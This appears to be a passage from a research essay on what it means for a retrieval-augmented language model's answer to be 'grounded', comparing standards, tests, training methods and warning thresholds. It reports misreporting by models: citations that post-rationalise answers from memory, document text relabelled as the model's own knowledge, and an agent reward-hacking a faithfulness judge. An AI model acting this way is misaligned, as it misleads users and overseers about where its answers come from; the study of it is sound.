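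Tracking is closest to dispositional and counterfactual accounts. In *The problem of the basing relation*, Evans builds a dispositional theory on the observation that a belief is kept or lost along with its basis. An overdetermined answer passes if it would change to the new date when the page changes. Deleting the page would be an unfair test, because the model could still answer from memory. The shop with the refund policy needs tracking, and outsiders can test for it. But a model that answers from memory and uses the page only to look for contradictions would also pass. Someone also has to decide which changes are relevant. A change from 30 days to 14 surely is, but a change to 14,000 may not be, because it looks like a typing error.

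Truthful labelling resembles doxastic accounts in that it concerns what the model presents as its reasons. It also requires the label to be true, which brings it closer to mixed theories such as Ye's. The correct label for an overdetermined answer names both sources. This standard lets a model fill gaps in the retrieved documents without attributing the additions to them. However, checking a label can be as hard as checking contribution, and a truthfully labelled answer can still be wrong, as "30 days, from memory" would be if the figure were out of date.

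We now apply the standards to four ways the model could have reached the same answer. In each case, the model writes "1932" and cites only the passage. In the first two, we assume that the model would also accept a corrected page.

| How the model got the year | Support | Contribution | Tracking | Truthful labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the passage, with memory as an idle backup | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
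| From both, and either was enough | Pass | Pass | Pass | Incomplete |
| From memory, but it would accept a corrected page | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| From memory, and it would ignore a corrected page | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The bridge's date shouldn't change, so a reader who checks it is no worse off in any row. An operator mainly needs to avoid the last row. Contribution and tracking give different results in the third row, where the evidence about actual models is also weakest.

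### Matching tests to standards

A standard is little use to a buyer unless some test can show that a system fails it. The tests described in earlier sections need very different levels of access.

| Standard | Test that can reveal a failure | Access needed | Known errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | Entailment check or human reading | Text | Classifiers miss wrong dates and reject support spread over several passages. Model judges fill gaps from their own knowledge. |
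| Contribution | Block the passage's route to the answer while holding recall fixed | Internals | Hidden backups take over, and the altered states may never occur in ordinary use. There are no results yet for agreement cases. |
| Tracking | Edit the passages by small and large amounts | Text, plus probabilities to detect partial shifts | A copy or title left unedited looks like memory, and so does the sensible rejection of an absurd value. Prompts change the result. |
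| Truthful labelling, where the label is "memory" | Remove the passages | Text or probabilities | The passages may only have reminded the model of the answer. |
| Truthful labelling, where the label is a passage | The same as for contribution | Internals | The same as for contribution |

Removal tests are missing from the row for contribution because an answer that survives removal may still have come from the passage.

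The tests also differ in how much compute they need. Abbas and colleagues estimate that comparing probabilities with and without the passages takes two passes through the model for each claim, while ContextCite takes 32 to 256. A substitution test requires the model to write a new answer, which they estimate takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as their two passes.

It seems reasonable to require that the retrieved evidence support every answer and that the system as a whole track the evidence. To say that an answer is "based on" the evidence is to claim more than either. A developer can defend that claim when the model could hardly have known the answer otherwise, as with a private report, but there is currently no good way to defend it in the bridge example.

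### Should a model follow a false page?

One objection to tracking is that if a grounded model follows every change to its passages, the most grounded model is also the most easily misled by false passages. Qwen2.5-7B tracked its passages perfectly when it dated the first iPhone to 1967. Abbas and colleagues themselves say that a model behaves well when it rejects an impossible date.

A definition of groundedness should distinguish weighing a passage as evidence from giving whatever date the passage states. When a model weighs a passage, how far its answer moves depends on how good the evidence is.

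Suppose the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1957, with nothing else to choose between them. Memory gives 1932 and the passage gives 1957. If such passages are right 90% of the time, memory is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds are

$$\frac{P(1957)}{P(1932)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{9}{4}$$

The model should answer 1957 with about 69% confidence, and should probably mention the conflict. If its memory is instead right 99% of the time for famous bridges, the odds become 11 to 1 in favour of 1932, so the model should keep its answer. A simple substitution test would count the passage as ignored, even though it had its full effect by lowering the model's confidence in 1932 from 99% to 92%.

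Tracking should therefore require a model to adjust its confidence by the right amount, even if its answer stays the same. To measure that adjustment, a tester needs probabilities or well-calibrated statements of confidence, and an estimate of how reliable the pages are. A cruder test is to keep the facts in a passage the same and change its apparent source. An obedient model will give the same answer either way.

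An experiment in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It used GPT-4o to rewrite retrieved documents in the style of Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 63.9%, and it declined to answer 12.8% of the questions, up from 0.6%, sometimes even when a document contained the answer. The model may have treated the posts as less reliable, or it may have been less able to extract answers from them. Style is also a poor guide to reliability, and a model that gives less weight to slang may give too much to false claims written like an encyclopaedia entry.

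Some training methods strongly push models to follow retrieved text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses a probe to find retrieved sentences that conflict with the model's memory, marks them, and trains the model to pay more attention to them. One of its benchmarks, ConFiQA, puts false statements in the passages and tests whether the model's answers follow them. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 49.0% to 91.7% on the simplest ConFiQA questions, but only from 46.0% to 53.3% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

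This training clearly changes how the model treats its passages. But a higher score on ConFiQA means the model repeated more falsehoods from its passages, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model that assesses passages carefully from one that accepts them uncritically. The extra training signal also applies only where the probe detects a conflict. If the passage and the model's memory both give 1932, the probe should mark nothing, so the method has no direct effect on which of them the model uses.

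Whether a chatbot is at fault for obeying its documents depends on the documents. A shop's refund page sets the policy rather than reporting it, so a chatbot that contradicts the page is wrong. A web page about the bridge only reports a date, which may be wrong. A developer could reasonably require a chatbot to obey the first kind of page and weigh the second as evidence, but should tell customers which of these "grounded" means.

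### Listing memory as a source

Wallat and colleagues propose that a model which answers from memory should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This conflicts with the usual way of scoring citations, in which leaving a remembered sentence uncited lowers the model's citation recall. A developer who optimises for recall has a reason to train models to post-rationalise.

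Shen and colleagues built a system that cites both retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge. In one example, the system has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A retrieved document shows that the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't name the capital. The model copies the relevant sentence as one reference. It then writes a second, "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", marks it as its own knowledge with a confidence of 0.8, and cites both in the answer.

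The researchers had the model write several documents from memory and used the share that contained the right answer as the training target for its confidence. They also gave extra weight in training to the references, citation markers and confidence scores, because these make up only a small part of the text.

Training raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 57% with prompting alone to 76% on questions where the model knew the answer but the retrieved documents lacked it. When a sentence cited the model's memory, the statement the model had written from memory supported that sentence 90% of the time, up from 82%. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

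Those figures measure support and calibration, not whether the labels were true, and Shen and colleagues found some labels that were false. When a document contained an answer the model didn't know, the model sometimes rewrote the document and presented the result as memory. With prompting alone, about 14% of the statements that Llama-3.1-8B labelled as its own knowledge were rewritten from the document in this way. Training reduced the figure to about 5%, but for the 70B model it only fell from 11.1% to 10.5%. The researchers call this practice plagiarism, but they chose not to penalise it because a good rewrite can help the reader.

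This is the reverse of post-rationalisation, since the model fails to report a document it used instead of citing one it didn't use. The researchers could detect this only because they had established that the model couldn't answer from memory. When a document and the model's memory agree, their checks will accept either label.

Their model also cited documents more when it had learned the answer well than when it had learned it only slightly. Post-rationalisation would produce that pattern, but so would a model that recognises a correct document and relies on it with more confidence.

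The design does have one advantage over ordinary citations. The model writes its references before its answer, so the references can influence the answer. A researcher could test whether they do by changing "Amsterdam" in the reference and letting the model continue.

### Does training change reliance or only its appearance?

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent to make better use of what it finds. The seven-billion-parameter agent alternates between writing down its thoughts and reading search results until it answers. Earlier training had rewarded only correct answers. The researchers added a small reward whenever a language model judged that the agent's thoughts made proper use of the search results.

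| Version of the agent | Thoughts judged faithful to the results | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 60.8% | 43.1% |
| Also rewarded for following the required format | 36.3% | 43.6% |
| Also rewarded for faithful thoughts, after a delay | 69.7% | 44.7% |
| Also rewarded for faithful thoughts from the start | 76.6% | 43.3% |

These are averages over seven sets of questions. The delayed reward improved both measures, and the gain in accuracy is a good sign because the judge did not grade the answers for correctness. But the same judge supplied the reward in training and the faithfulness scores afterwards, so some of the increase in faithfulness may come from the agent learning to write what this judge scores highly. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they applied the reward from the start. The faithfulness score rose further, but the agent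 answered fewer questions correctly, which they describe as a form of reward hacking.

The agent rewarded for its format often went straight from one set of results to its next search without discussing what it had found, and its faithfulness score was the lowest of the four. Yet it answered as many questions correctly as the original agent, while a baseline that answered without searching got only 18% right. Many of the agent's correct answers therefore probably depended on the documents, even though its thoughts hardly mentioned them. If so, an agent could presumably also learn to discuss documents that don't affect its answer.

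A reward based on removing evidence is harder to earn with words alone. *CARE-3D* (2026) trains agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes. After an agent receives evidence it requested, the software replaces that evidence with a blank placeholder and measures how the likelihood changes. Evidence that makes a larger positive difference earns more reward. The paper uses this reward because a correct answer can come from the model's prior expectations even if the evidence was irrelevant.

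With documents, such a reward would have the usual problem with overdetermination. A passage that raises the probability of "1932" from 0.80 to 0.97 would get little credit, however the model used it. The reward would usefully train an agent to look for evidence it lacks, but would do little to make it read a page that agrees with its memory.

The effect of training depends on what the reward measures. Rewarding supported citations or faithful-sounding thoughts directly improves the text, but may or may not improve reliance. Training on conflicts between memory and passage does change which one the model follows. Researchers could check whether a method has improved tracking by running the same substitution test before and after training, with kinds of edits that the training didn't include. This still wouldn't show what the model does when memory and passage agree.

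### When is a warning worth showing?

Instead of retraining a model, a developer could try to detect when it answers from memory and add a warning, such as "this claim may not come from the cited source". Any detector will make mistakes, so warnings are worth adding only if the correct ones help more than the false ones harm.

Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed answer from memory cost $c$. The detector's precision $p$ is the share of its warnings that are correct. A correct warning saves $c$, so the expected gain per warning is

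$$pc - (1-p) = p(1+c) - 1$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss and a false warning are equally bad, more than half of the warnings must be correct. If a miss is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be correct.

Abbas and colleagues applied this rule to their entropy-based detector. Its highest precision was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 45 of 100 warnings would be correct and 55 false, for a net loss of 10 if misses and false alarms count equally. With this equal weighting, warnings didn't benefit any model. If a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, the same 100 warnings would produce a net gain of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80. At that ratio, warnings reduced the weighted error total by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but didn't help the other three models.

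Much of this happens because answers from memory are rare. Suppose a detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 10% of other answers. If 20% of answers come from memory, its precision is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08), or about 0.56. If only 8% do, its precision falls to about 0.30, so warnings are least useful for systems that rarely answer from memory.

Even the 0.45 is probably higher than a real product would achieve, because nobody would specify which date or number the detector should examine. It also comes from conflict cases, so the precision in agreement cases is unknown.

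The right value of $c$ depends on the use. An undetected answer from memory does almost no harm to a reader who wants the date of a bridge, but it could do a great deal at a hospital that has just withdrawn a study. The right value also depends on how readers react to the warnings. The largest saving that Abbas and colleagues found, 46%, required a cost ratio of five to one and warnings on 35% of claims. If a third of all claims carry a warning, many readers will start to ignore the warnings, including the correct ones.
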